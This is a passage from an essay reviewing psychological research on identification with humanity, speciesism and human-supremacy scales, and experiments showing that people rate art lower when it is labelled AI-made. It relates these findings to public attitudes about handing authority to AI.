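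High scorers could take either side in the dispute over a handover to AI. The Anthropic employees whom Mills described appealed to cured diseases and prevented disasters, an argument that should attract anyone who badly wants to help people everywhere. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian thinking, identification with humanity correlated at .33 with the view that people should promote everyone's good impartially, and at −.19 with accepting harm to some people for the sake of a greater good. This suggests that high scorers would want the benefits of AI to reach everybody but might object if that meant giving up self-government. Their vote would depend on whether they considered losing self-government a harm, which the scale does not measure.

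### Belonging and concern

McFarland and colleagues treated the nine questions as measures of one attitude. Reysen and Hackett (2016), in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, used factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found two clusters in each of three samples. One was about belonging, as in saying "we" or feeling close, and the other was about helping, responsibility and loyalty. The second cluster accounted for much of the scale's association with prosocial values. This association is a little circular, because people who say they want to help others will naturally also say they value helping.

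Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2021), in *Identification with all humanity*, tested the scale on 1,930 students in the United States, Poland, France, Mexico and Chile. In every country the answers fitted one overall attitude with two parts, so Reysen and Hackett's clusters are real but closely related. Each question was also linked to the overall attitude about equally strongly in every country, so researchers can compare what the scale predicts in different countries, though comparing average scores would need a stricter test.

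*Efficient Measurement of Global Human Identification and Citizenship*, a later paper, divided the second cluster again. In its sample of 1,369 adults, chosen to match the German population, the questions about caring and helping separated from those about loyalty and responsible citizenship. Those two attitudes could conflict when a machine could do the work instead of people. Someone who thinks that AI would run hospitals better than people do has a reason to welcome it out of concern for patients, but may still feel that loyalty to humans counts against it. Adding the answers together would hide this conflict.

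### Caring about people and admiring the species

Michelle Luke and Gregory Maio measured a different attitude, humanity-esteem, which is how favourably or unfavourably a person views humankind. *Do you love humanity?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes their ten-item questionnaire, which includes "On the whole, I am satisfied with the evolution of humanity", and a shorter version that asks how favourable people are toward human beings in general.

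They also showed that this opinion can shift. Some participants saw positive images of humankind, such as a child kissing an older relative above a slogan about the benefits of family. Others saw negative images, such as a Palestinian man carrying a dying boy, with a slogan that blamed unrest for the deaths of innocents. The positive images raised humanity-esteem and made participants less inclined to distinguish between groups of people, while the negative images did the reverse.

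People can care about others without having a high opinion of the species. An aid worker who has seen the aftermath of several massacres may think poorly of humans and still help whoever needs it, while someone who marvels at the moon landings may never give money to a stranger. The word "humanity" makes the two attitudes easy to confuse because it can also mean kindness. Partly for that reason, *Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek et al., 2026), a survey of 9,807 people in 45 countries, asked separately about "people all over the world".

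The difference might affect how people judge AI. Ruth's pride in cathedrals and physics would give her a high score for humanity-esteem, and an AI system that outdid both could hurt that pride. The aid worker has no such pride, and she might even favour a handover because she cares about people and doubts that they can look after one another. Humanity-esteem is also closer to the regard for Poland or Britain measured in the surveys of national feeling, which mainly covered how people valued and identified with the country, not whether they would help its citizens. A researcher who wanted to repeat those surveys with humanity as the group would do better to start from Luke and Maio's questionnaire.

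### Contact with AI and robots

Social identity theory implies that people feel their membership of a group more strongly when they are aware of an out-group. Wang and Peng applied this to AI, arguing that people see AI as an out-group when it seems humanlike and close to human ability, and that it is more likely to seem that way to people who understand how it works. They therefore distinguished AI exposure, the use of products that require little understanding, from AI experience, hands-on use that requires some.

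In their first survey, of 806 Chinese adults, AI experience correlated at .30 with identification with humankind, while exposure did not reliably correlate with it. When they repeated the survey six months later with 886 people, experience was linked to identification only through the belief that AI was humanlike and near human level. A third survey, of 981 people, controlled for education, age, time abroad and the fear that AI will take almost all jobs. Experience still predicted identification (standardised weight .14), as did the belief in humanlike AI (.21) and the fear about jobs (.14). People with more exposure identified slightly less with humankind. Together, the predictors explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in identification.

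These three surveys used the subtracted score, so a weaker attachment to China would produce the same result as a stronger attachment to humanity. More than a quarter of the respondents had studied AI-related subjects, and they may feel differently about their country than other Chinese adults do. A fourth study partly avoids this problem because it used raw totals. Among 177 people, AI experience correlated with identification at .36 in China and at .71 in the United States. But unlike the subtracted score, raw totals don't correct for people who tick high answers throughout. This habit raises the correlation because a high answer means more experience on one questionnaire and more identification on the other. The .71 correlation is so large that some of it probably comes from this habit.

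The surveys cannot show which came first either. People with a wide interest in the world may be quicker to take up new technology. Wang and Peng collected the data for their first two surveys in 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT, when hands-on experience of AI was much less common. The later 45-country survey tested culture, wealth and globalisation as predictors, but not experience of AI.

Experiments about robots give better evidence of cause. In 2020 the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies with a total of 3,312 participants. Reminding people of the growing robot workforce reduced their prejudice against other groups and made them more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, the reminder led participants to pay in-group and out-group workers more equally. A stronger sense of common human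 identity, which the researchers called panhumanism, statistically accounted for the effect in the last two studies. The researchers accepted that automation can also worsen relations between groups.

The surveys and experiments both suggest that people can see AI as an out-group, a possibility that social identity theory alone left open. However, they measured how people felt about and treated other humans, and neither project asked whether a robot deserved credit for a painting or should hold public office. People can become closer to one another without wanting to deny AI anything. The robots in the experiments were also rivals for jobs, and a threat to someone's wages differs from a threat to humanity's status or its right to make decisions.

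### Whether the attachment is secure

Some evidence suggests that identification with humanity is a secure attachment. Hamer and McFarland (2023), in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, report that people who identify more with all humanity tend to be less blindly patriotic, less self-centred and less willing to manipulate others. Hagel and colleagues cite correlations as low as −.34 with the need for social approval. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* reports that many people think a morally mature person would identify with all humanity, even when they do not do so themselves, so respondents know which answer looks good. The negative correlations make it less likely that respondents are mainly trying to give that answer, because those who most need approval would then score highest rather than lower.

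But wanting approval for oneself is different from wanting recognition for one's group, just as self-esteem proved almost unrelated to collective narcissism. None of the nine questions is about whether humanity gets the respect it deserves, or how the respondent would feel if it did not. Ruth and Anil could both truthfully answer "very much" when asked about loyalty to all humankind. If Ruth also thinks of humans everywhere as family, they might get the same total.

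It is also unclear whether identification with humanity grows out of satisfied needs, as secure identification with a nation seems to. Hagel and colleagues asked 3,056 adults in England and Germany how their parents had treated them. Kind and supportive parenting explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in identification, and in England two forms of bad parenting were also associated with slightly higher scores. In the 45-country survey, Hamer and colleagues found the strongest identification in India, South Africa and Ghana, and identification was generally stronger where the quality of life was lower. Country averages are weak evidence about individuals, but these averages do not support the idea that people must be comfortable before they can care about everyone.

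Hagel and colleagues also found that how far people saw their parents as global citizens explained about a third of the variation in whether they saw themselves that way. Some people may remember their parents as more like themselves than they were. But if the figure is even roughly right, a broad attachment to humanity often has the same sort of origin as the football supporter's belief in his local club. Childhood contact with other groups may be a better basis for it. In samples of 313 American students and 1,000 Polish adults, Hamer and McFarland found that people who had mixed with other groups as children, had friends among them or had exchanged help with them identified more with humanity as adults. Someone who came to care about foreigners by knowing some has evidence about what foreigners are like, but not about whether people or machines should govern.

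Another difficulty is that the scale compares only human groups, and none of its questions are about anything outside humanity. A person gets a high adjusted score by showing strangers abroad the concern that others reserve for their compatriots. Someone who answers "very much" to all nine questions may regard humans as one species among many or as entitled to rule the others.

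## Scales of human supremacy and speciesism

The scale of identification with humanity compares only groups of people, but psychologists who study attitudes to animals have questionnaires that measure the belief that humans outrank other species. People who hold this belief more strongly are somewhat more prejudiced against other people, though the link is weak in the largest sample. Experiments suggest that two views underlie this belief, one that every species should look after its own and one that humans matter more from every standpoint. These views resemble secure and defensive attachment, but neither includes a complaint about recognition. The research is also about whose life or interests count for more, whereas a handover to AI is about who is in charge.

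### Two sets of six statements

Human supremacy is the belief that humans rank above other animals and have the right to rule over them. *Why do right-wing adherents engage in more animal exploitation and meat consumption?* (Dhont and Hodson, 2014) measured this belief with six statements that Belgian adults rated from 1 to 5.

Speciesism means giving similar interests different weight depending on the species of the being that has them. A speciesist thinks that a horse's pain matters less than a person's even when the two pains are equally bad. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) built a Speciesism Scale, which also has six statements, rated from 1 to 7.

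The table gives both sets in shortened wording. "Reversed" marks a statement that raises the score when people disagree with it.

| Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale | Speciesism Scale |
|---|---|
| An animal's life is worth less than a human's | Morally, animals count for less than humans in every case |
| Animals rank below humans | People may use animals in any way they like |
| It is quite normal that humans dominate other species | Circuses may keep animals to entertain people |
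| Humans and animals should become more equal (reversed) | People may trade animals as they trade possessions |
| Ideally, people would treat animals as equals (reversed) | Chimpanzees should have some legal rights, such as protection from torture (reversed) |
| More equal treatment of other species is important (reversed) | Scientists may do medical experiments on animals that nobody would do on a human |

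The human supremacy scale is about rank and equality, while most of the speciesism scale is about what people may do to animals. A farmer who is sure a human life is worth more than a cow's but hates circuses and cattle markets could score high on the first and fairly low on the second.

Caviola and colleagues began by having 1,108 Americans rate 27 statements online. They left out statements about the ethics of eating meat, fish and eggs because these formed a separate cluster. They then cut four of the remaining ten statements because each overlapped with another. One of the four said that some beings matter more than others merely because of their species, which is nearly the definition of speciesism. The researchers aimed for a balance between abstract statements and concrete examples. Concrete examples can identify people who reject speciesism in the abstract but approve of hunting for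 sport, though the answers may also depend on factual beliefs, such as how much circus animals suffer. The resulting scores are stable, correlating at .88 when 333 people answered again four weeks later.

### Hierarchy among people and over animals

Social dominance orientation is the preference for hierarchy among groups. A typical statement from its scale is "Some groups of people are simply not the equals of others". Dhont and Hodson argued that people with this preference also want humans to dominate animals, and that they justify this dominance with beliefs in human supremacy. Two research teams found correlations among these attitudes.

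| Sample | Scale | Correlated with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 adults, nearly all Belgian | Human supremacy | Social dominance orientation | .18 |
| 489 Belgian adults | Human supremacy | Social dominance orientation | .26 |
| 242 American adults | Speciesism | Social dominance orientation | .42 |
| 242 American adults | Speciesism | Sexism | .41 |
| 242 American adults | Speciesism | Racism | .32 |
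| 242 American adults | Speciesism | Homophobia | .17 |

Human supremacy beliefs were less strongly related to a preference for hierarchy among people than speciesism was. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison, since the second Belgian sample came partly from an organisation that promotes eating less meat, and more than a third of it was vegetarian or vegan. But the gap would make sense if approving of the use of animals in circuses and experiments requires some callousness that believing humans rank above animals does not. Among the Americans, speciesism correlated at −.46 with empathic concern for other people.

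When Caviola and colleagues controlled for social dominance orientation, the correlation of speciesism with racism fell from .32 to .01, and its correlation with homophobia fell from .17 to .04. Its correlation with sexism was still .20. They concluded that a general preference for hierarchy drives both speciesism and prejudice against groups of people. That may be right, but controlling for social dominance orientation removes whatever the measures share with it, whether it causes the prejudices or results from them.

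In *Longitudinal effects of human supremacy beliefs and vegetarianism threat on moral exclusion*, Leite, Dhont and Hodson followed 219 Americans for 16 months. People with stronger human supremacy beliefs at the start tended later to exclude animals of every kind from moral concern, which is some evidence that the beliefs precede the exclusion.

In the largest study of the link with prejudice, *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, Jaeger (2024) analysed how far 56,759 people in 46 European countries agreed in 2008 with a single statement, that "humans were meant to rule over nature". He compared people who would not like a neighbour of another race with everyone else. The prejudiced group had 1.28 times the odds of giving a more supremacist answer, or 1.22 times after he controlled for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics. If half of the unprejudiced people agreed with the statement,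 an odds ratio of 1.28 would mean that about 56 per cent of the prejudiced people did.

The difference is small, though in so large a sample it is unlikely to be due to chance. The statement is also about nature in general, and a park ranger who believes in careful stewardship might agree with it. Religious people agreed with it more than others with the same education and politics, which recalls Governor Moore's appeal to Genesis. In a second study, of 1,566 Dutch adults, Jaeger found that prejudice against immigrants correlated at .22 with a favourable view of conventional meat production and at .12 with how often people ate meat.

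The correlation of .32 between speciesism and racism gives limited support to the charge, which a supporter of AI could make, that putting humans first is just racism with a larger in-group. If both scores follow a bell curve, about six in ten people who are above average in speciesism are also above average in racism, compared with five in ten if the two were unrelated. A person's view of animals is therefore a poor guide to their view of other races, and probably a worse guide to why they oppose AI government.

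People with strong supremacy beliefs also distinguish more sharply between animals. Krings, Dhont and Salmen (2021), in *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals*, asked 196 British adults how far they felt obliged to show concern for various species. On a seven-point scale, pets scored 0.69 points above farm animals among people low in supremacy beliefs and 1.34 points above among people high in them. A second survey found the same pattern after controlling for social dominance orientation. If the pattern extends to AI, people with strong supremacy beliefs may react quite differently to a chatbot they treat as a companion than to software that sorts invoices, and a single question about "AI" would not capture that difference.

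### What the Speciesism Scale measures

Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* that "speciesism" had become an umbrella term. Some studies compare humans with animals, while others compare dogs with pigs. Some measure how much moral worth people give an animal, while others measure support for practices that harm it. These two attitudes don't always match, because many people who care about animals eat them, and some who rank humans higher still object to cruelty. Schenk and colleagues suggested a broader questionnaire covering several species and both kinds of attitude.

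Piazza replied in August 2026 with a paper of the same main title, *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*. He agreed that psychologists use the word "speciesism" loosely, but thought they should stop rather than build that looseness into their scales. He wants to return to the philosopher Peter Singer's definition of speciesism as a failure to give equal consideration to equal interests. He argues that, by that standard, five of the six items in the Speciesism Scale measure approval of using animals, and only the one about animals always counting for less resembles a judgment about equality. He also cites a 2021 Spanish study in which the scale was hard to distinguish from an existing measure of attitudes to animal use.

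His main worry is that the speciesism score may not show whether speciesism leads people to exploit animals, which is what researchers want to know. If the score already consists mostly of approval for exploiting animals, a high correlation between the two means little. Piazza thinks the Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale comes closer to Singer's idea. Researchers can at least use it to study the question, since supremacy beliefs correlated at .54 and .58 with acceptance of animal exploitation in the Belgian samples, which is high but well below 1.

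Piazza's count is a little harsh. The item about medical experiments concerns experiments that nobody would do on a human, so it does compare species, and the chimpanzee item is about legal rights. His preferred scale also tests Singer's idea imperfectly. Someone may value a mouse's life less than a human's because the mouse has fewer plans and attachments to lose. That person would agree that the lives are unequal without discounting any interest that mice and humans share.

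Still, his point about explanation holds, and it also applies to AI. If a researcher adapted the Speciesism Scale to ask whether people may delete AI systems at will and should keep them out of public office, the scores would predict opposition to AI government very well, but only because the second question already measures that opposition. To explain it, the researcher would need to measure something else, such as a belief about human rank or a sense of grievance.

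### Choosing between a human and a chimpanzee

An experiment can get closer to Singer's definition than a questionnaire by comparing two beings that differ only in species. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried this in six studies in *Humans first*. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,919, after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks.

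In the first study, 250 participants read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solving puzzles for scientists. Some of the chimpanzees and some of the humans had lower mental capacity, with no self-awareness and no sense of right and wrong. Others had higher capacity, including some language and the ability to feel grief and guilt. Participants were explicitly told that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities and that all of them could suffer equally. They then imagined that two individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one.

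When both had higher capacity, 78 per cent would save the human, 3 per cent would save the chimpanzee, and the rest thought either choice equally right. Even when the chimpanzee was more capable, 66 per cent would save the human and 14 per cent the chimpanzee. The researchers excluded people who still rated the chimpanzees as less able than equally capable humans, but including these people did not change the pattern.

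The second study is closer to the case of AI because it involved hypothetical chimpanzees whose minds scientists had enhanced to the human level or beyond. Among 253 participants, 85 per cent put the human first when the human was more capable, and 70 per cent did so when the two were equal. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53 per cent still put the human first and 29 per cent put the chimpanzee first. (One sentence in the paper reverses the 53 per cent figure, but the table and results section show that it refers to the human.) Greater ability in the chimpanzee therefore weakened the preference for humans considerably but did not reverse it.

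Participants were also more likely to favour the more capable patient when both were chimpanzees (62 per cent) than when both were human (51 per cent).

Some philosophers argue that impaired humans have full moral status because they belong to a species whose members are typically able. To test whether ordinary people think this way, researchers invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. They told some participants that a typical Atlan has a mind as advanced as a human's and others that a typical Atlan has a mind like a monkey's. The description made no reliable difference. When choosing between a human and an Atlan, 55 per cent put the human first in one version and 60 per cent in the other. A third group chose between humans and monkeys with the same range of abilities, and 85 per cent put the human first.

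The large gap between monkeys and Atlans led to another study, with 249 participants. They rated the mental capacities of typical monkeys and typical Atlans about equally, yet 57 per cent would harm a monkey to help a human and only 35 per cent would harm an Atlan. Caviola and colleagues suspect a specific bias against animals but call the evidence exploratory, since participants may have found it harder to imagine a clever monkey. If the bias is real, some of what the animal scales measure does not apply to AI, which is neither human nor animal.

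Schenk and colleagues criticise dilemmas of this kind because a forced choice favours one species whatever the participant does. Most of the questions in *Humans first* avoid this problem because participants could answer that both choices were equally right or that the rescuer should flip a coin. Many did, especially when the other being was an Atlan. However, the dilemmas are still remote from ordinary life, and they are all about who gets help or who gets hurt. They don't show whether a participant who would save the human from a fatal disease also thinks an enhanced chimpanzee could sit in parliament.

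### Looking after one's own and mattering more

People could favour humans in these dilemmas for two reasons. One is species-relativism, the view that members of any species should put their own species first. Caviola and colleagues compare this to an American saying "America first" while accepting that a French person may say "France first". The other is species-absolutism, the view that humans have greater value than other species from every standpoint. They compare this to American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is superior to every other nation.

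Relativists and absolutists would both want a human rescuer to help humans first, so the researchers varied the rescuer's species. In one study's scenario, an accident had trapped some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of similar ability, and a rescuer could take food to only one group. Of the participants who judged a human rescuer, 79 per cent thought the food should go to the humans. Of those who judged a chimpanzee rescuer, 60 per cent thought it should go to the chimpanzees. The two figures would be equally high if everyone were a relativist, whereas very few people would want the chimpanzee to feed other chimpanzees if everyone were an absolutist.

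Another study, with 214 participants, replaced the chimpanzees with two extraterrestrial species, the Atlans and the Bredlans, and described all three species as equally advanced.

| Rescuer | Choice | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Atlan or human | 40.1% | 46.3% | 13.6% |
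| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

The last row is the clearest test of absolutism, because the Atlan has no kin to favour. Nearly three-quarters of participants wanted a coin toss, and the human led the Bredlan by only eight percentage points. In the third row, about one participant in seven expected an Atlan to save a human over another Atlan. Absolutism therefore exists but is uncommon when the other beings are as advanced as humans. Relativism is much more common, though participants also showed a strong preference for treating everybody alike.

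The researchers had expected religious people to lean towards absolutism, because some traditions give humans a special place in creation, but they found no such relation. They also say that the absolutist tendency may be mostly implicit and that most people might not endorse it on reflection, but they leave this for further research. Each participant judged only one kind of rescuer, so the percentages show how common each judgment is, but not which individuals are relativists or absolutists.

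### Whether these are the secure and defensive attachments

Anil sounds like a relativist. A relativist can be loyal to humans without thinking they are the best species, and accepts that other species may be just as loyal to their own. Ruth, who thinks of humans as the species that built the cathedrals, sounds more like an absolutist. Absolutist beliefs are close to two parts of the definition of collective narcissism, that the group is exceptional and that it is entitled to special treatment.

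An absolutist need not share the third part of collective narcissism, the belief that others do not sufficiently recognise the group. A bishop may be certain that humans stand above every other creature and not feel slighted when a biologist disagrees. A relativist can also be resentful. Someone who thinks that each species should favour its own might be furious with AI engineers because he regards them as deserters. The distinction between absolutism and relativism therefore need not match the one between collective narcissism and secure identification, and a person's answer about Atlans would not reveal whether they felt aggrieved. Relativism is also a view about what one ought to do, while secure identification is a feeling about one's group that may come with no such view.

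Dhont and Hodson's surveys did include something like a grievance, in a separate scale of the threat people see in vegetarianism, with statements such as "Vegetarians should have more respect for our traditional eating customs". Scores on that scale correlated with human supremacy beliefs at only .18 in the first sample and .30 in the second, so many people who ranked humans above animals evidently did not feel insulted by vegetarians. The offenders in these statements are other people, like the engineers Ruth resents, but the customs at stake belong to a country or a family rather than to humanity.

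Both views also have odd consequences for AI. If AI systems counted as a species, a relativist would have to say that AI systems should put their own species first. That would give humans a strong reason to keep them out of government, but Anil's reason is different. He thinks people should decide how they live. An absolutist would want an AI to put humans first, but so would many people who aren't absolutists, just as a patient wants a surgeon to put patients first without thinking that patients are worth more than surgeons.

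### When the other party is more able

The animal scales run from human dominance to equality. None of their statements describes animals governing people, because nobody proposes it, so a handover of control to AI falls outside the scales' range. Someone who strongly agrees that humans and animals should be equal might still oppose being governed by a more capable being, precisely because that would be unequal.

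Ability and worth also go together in the statements about animals, but they may not for AI. A person who agrees that animals rank below humans could be thinking of intelligence, moral importance or both, and would give the same answer in each case. With AI, one respondent might accept that a system is better than people at mathematics and medicine but think that it has no interests to consider. Another might worry that it can suffer even though it keeps making mistakes. These two respondents would get similar total scores, although they hold opposite views.

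The studies of enhanced chimpanzees come closest to filling this gap, and they suggest that many people's preference for humans would weaken as the other party became more capable. But in the first of those studies, higher mental capacity included grief, guilt and some sense of right and wrong. An AI could outperform every human at practical tasks without having any of these. The chimpanzees also had a claim to medicine because they would die without it, and nobody argues for AI in government on that ground.

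Moral consideration for AI, meaning counting its interests for its own sake, is therefore separate from AI authorship of the future. People can want to protect chimpanzees from torture without wanting to obey them. Similarly, someone could support strict rules against mistreating AI systems and still vote against giving them authority. Someone else could see AI systems as mere tools and still put them in charge of a budget because they were good at managing it.

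It is unclear whether a preference for hierarchy would make people more or less accepting of AI. People who score high on social dominance orientation might defend humans' place at the top, as they seem to do with animals, or they might accept that a more capable system should rule, since they already believe that some groups belong above others. Respondents in the animal studies never faced that choice, because humans were already at the top in every comparison with real animals.

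## Experiments that label the same artwork as human-made or AI-made

People tend to rate the same picture or story lower when they believe that AI made it. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, interpret this as a way to protect a shaken belief in human uniqueness. If they are right, some resistance to AI authorship has an origin that could support a debunking argument. Later experiments fit somewhat better with the explanation that people care about the experience, intention and effort behind a work.

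### From the label to creativity and awe

Millet and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 participants in total. Some participants saw an artwork labeled as human-made, and others saw the same artwork labeled as AI-made. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, a difference in ratings should come from the label and not from the picture. One of the experiments was large and preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data.

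People liked an artwork less, found it less creative, and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. According to Millet and colleagues, the label makes the work seem less creative, so people feel less awe and therefore like it less.

Researchers test such a chain with mediation analysis, which estimates each link and multiplies the estimates. Suppose that the AI label lowers creativity ratings by 0.6 points, that each point of creativity is associated with 0.5 points more awe, and that each point of awe is associated with 0.4 points more liking. The chain would then account for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 points of the drop in liking. The method is weak because only the label is randomly assigned, while participants supply the creativity and awe ratings themselves. Someone who has come to dislike a picture may then rate it as less creative, and the analysis could produce much the same result.

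The label mattered more to people who believe that creativity is uniquely human. People who fully hold this belief think that only humans are creative and that creativity is part of what makes them human. The argument for a defensive motive depends heavily on this result.

### A small effect that varies

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis of dozens of experiments, supports the basic finding. The AI label had a moderate negative effect on what people thought a work meant, including how creative and profound they found it, and small negative effects on emotional responses and the perception of basic features such as colour. No failed replication of the 2023 experiments seems to have appeared.

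The results varied considerably between studies, however, and de Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art. Older participants showed more bias, and according to *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026), it was also stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists typically use it as a material. That presentation may make people think of machines replacing humans, and so react more strongly than they would to an ordinary gallery label.

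The AI label has a small effect on ratings of writing too. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported no meaningful effect for some of the writing tested. The same researchers later ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants and consistently found a penalty, according to the abstract reprinted in *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026). Michigan Ross reported in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* that ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent, which is easy to miss in a small study.

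Some experiments may exaggerate the preference for human-labelled art by showing both labels to the same person. Columbia Business School describes research in which participants valued AI-labelled art 62 per cent less in one exercise. But they rated human-labelled art as more creative and valuable only when they saw it next to AI-labelled art, perhaps because the comparison made them want to reward the human artist.

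Art labelled as AI-made also gets lower ratings when people see only one picture. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed a single AI-generated picture to each of 316 American adults, while another 154 saw none. Of those who saw a picture, 159 read that a human artist had made it and 157 read that AI had. Average appreciation was 4.93 out of 7 with the human label and 4.32 with the AI label, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 63 per cent of the time.

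### Defending a belief or applying it

Millet and colleagues conclude that people rate art lower when it is labelled as AI-made because they want to keep creativity for humans. But people who already believe that only humans can be creative may just be inferring from the label that the work is not creative.

We would expect a larger label effect among people who think creativity is uniquely human, whether or not they are defending anything. Similarly, someone who thinks only people can be brave will call a firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house braver than a robot that does the same, even if she doesn't feel threatened by the robot. The more firmly she holds that belief, the bigger the difference she will see between them.

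A participant who rates the same picture as less creative when it is labelled AI-made may be judging how it was made rather than how it looks, so the lower score is not clearly a mistake. Most people would likewise say that an original painting took more creativity than a forger's perfect copy, even though the two look the same.

A defensive motive could still explain why someone believes that only humans create. Ruth might believe it because it flatters humanity, and then apply it calmly to every picture she sees. The experiments measured how strongly people held this belief, but not why they held it. They also didn't measure collective narcissism or secure identification, so it is unknown whether people like Ruth mark down AI art more than people like Anil, who might prefer a human painting out of affection for the people who paint.

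### Whether the label makes people feel threatened

If people devalue AI art to defend themselves, they should feel threatened. Malecki and colleagues asked participants how far AI threatens human identity, including by blurring the line between humans and machines (distinctiveness threat). One statement was that advances in AI challenge "the very essence of what it means to be human". Average agreement was 3.73 out of 7 after an AI-labelled picture, 3.75 after a human-labelled one and 3.78 among people who had seen no picture. The AI label reduced appreciation, but there was no sign that it increased the perceived threat.

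Defence could still explain the low ratings in two ways. Participants rated the picture before they answered the questions about threat, so marking it down might already have made them feel better. In that case, people who admired the AI-labelled picture should have felt the most threatened, but appreciation had no reliable relation to identity threat, and people who admired the picture more were slightly less worried about practical harms such as lost jobs. The second possibility is harder to exclude. Most people already know that AI makes pictures, so seeing one more may add nothing to a threat they feel all the time. Malecki and colleagues also cite two studies by another team in which AI music and artworks did increase the perceived threat to human identity.

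The large series of experiments on creative writing also provides evidence against threat as the explanation. In two of the 16 experiments, each with just over 900 participants, the researchers measured how authentic the writing seemed and how much it threatened the reader's identity. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the penalty, but identity threat did not. A more humanlike rival should also be more threatening. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment, but three later experiments with larger samples did not replicate this. Reading an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities made no difference to the penalty either.

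These are fairly good tests, though they rely on people noticing and admitting that they feel threatened. Authenticity also has an advantage as an explanation because it is close to approval, so a reader may call a story inauthentic just because they dislike it.

One experiment did find that a threat increased the bias. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, asked 120 Chinese students to choose between pairs of paintings, one supposedly by a company's employees and the other by AI. Half read that the company might buy the AI to make its artists' work easier, and the others read that it might replace most of the artists. The second group chose the AI paintings less often on all four questions, and the difference was largest for which painting they preferred (d = 1.26, or one and a quarter standard deviations).

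The students believed they were evaluating a product, so a vote for the AI could lead to somebody losing a job. Anyone who sympathised with the artists had a reason to choose the artists' paintings, regardless of their views on human uniqueness. The experiment shows that people respond to a threat to artists' livelihoods, which is different from a threat to humanity's status.

### Experience, intention and effort

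People may value a painting partly for the feeling, intention and effort that a person put into it. If so, they would value the same painting less when it is labelled as AI-made, even if they don't see machines as rivals to humans. They would likewise value a letter less on learning that the sender had copied it from a website.

Perceived effort seems to be part of why people rate art lower when it is labelled AI-made. In another of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues told 60 students about an invented AI called SuperPainter, which spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. The students thought SuperPainter made more effort than ordinary AI but less than human artists. They rated the paintings attributed to it as more creative, beautiful and refined than ordinary AI's, though they did not reliably like them more, and they still rated human-labelled paintings highest. But the students had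 also read that SuperPainter was an enhanced model that cost 500 million yuan to develop, so they may have expected better pictures from it regardless of effort.

The kind of work matters too. When 102 students rated ideas for using new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, the label had no reliable effect on how novel or useful the ideas seemed. If people were guarding human creativity in general, they should have guarded invention as well, so the result suggests that they care about the maker mainly when a work expresses something. However, the evidence for no effect was only moderate for usefulness and weak for novelty, and the ideas were minor inventions. Ruth, who is proud of human physics, might react differently to a machine that made a great discovery.

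*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments, with 651 British and American participants, that compared how people felt about creative work they had done with and without AI. When they had used AI, participants felt less authentic, less connected to the result and less motivated, and they felt more guilt, shame and disgust. Their sense that the work contained less of their love statistically accounted for the difference in authenticity, even after the researchers controlled for effort, uniqueness, quality and expense.

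These makers were judging their own work, not a rival's, so if the same feeling lies behind audiences' reactions, those reactions do not require hostility to an out-group. The finding also has some bearing on debunking, because an audience that thinks AI-assisted work contains less of its maker agrees with what many makers report, and the belief may therefore reflect a real difference. However, the study did not measure audiences, and makers might feel guilty partly because they know that audiences disapprove.

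Human involvement in an AI-written work does not necessarily make people value it more. In one of the experiments on creative writing, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories. Readers who thought a person had written the story with AI's help marked it down by almost exactly the same amount as those who thought AI had written it alone. If readers judged stories only by how much human experience and effort went into them, they should have marked the joint work down less. They may instead think that any use of AI makes a work inauthentic, or suspect that the person did very little.

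### What people like when nobody tells them

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes it less plausible that the AI label has an effect because people find AI pictures worse and use the label as a clue to quality. The paper analyses a 2024 test from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, in which more than 11,000 people guessed which of 50 pictures were human-made and were asked to name their favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures (52 per cent). Even the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47 per cent of the time.

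They often did so without knowing it. Among people who judged their own favourite, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6 per cent of other respondents judging the same pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or may conclude that a human made it because it moved them. Their data cannot fully separate the two. In either case, many people who dislike AI art object more to where it comes from than to how it looks. That fits both a wish to defend humanity and a wish for a human maker. The respondents were readers of one blog, who are an unusual group.

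### Bias without a threatened identity

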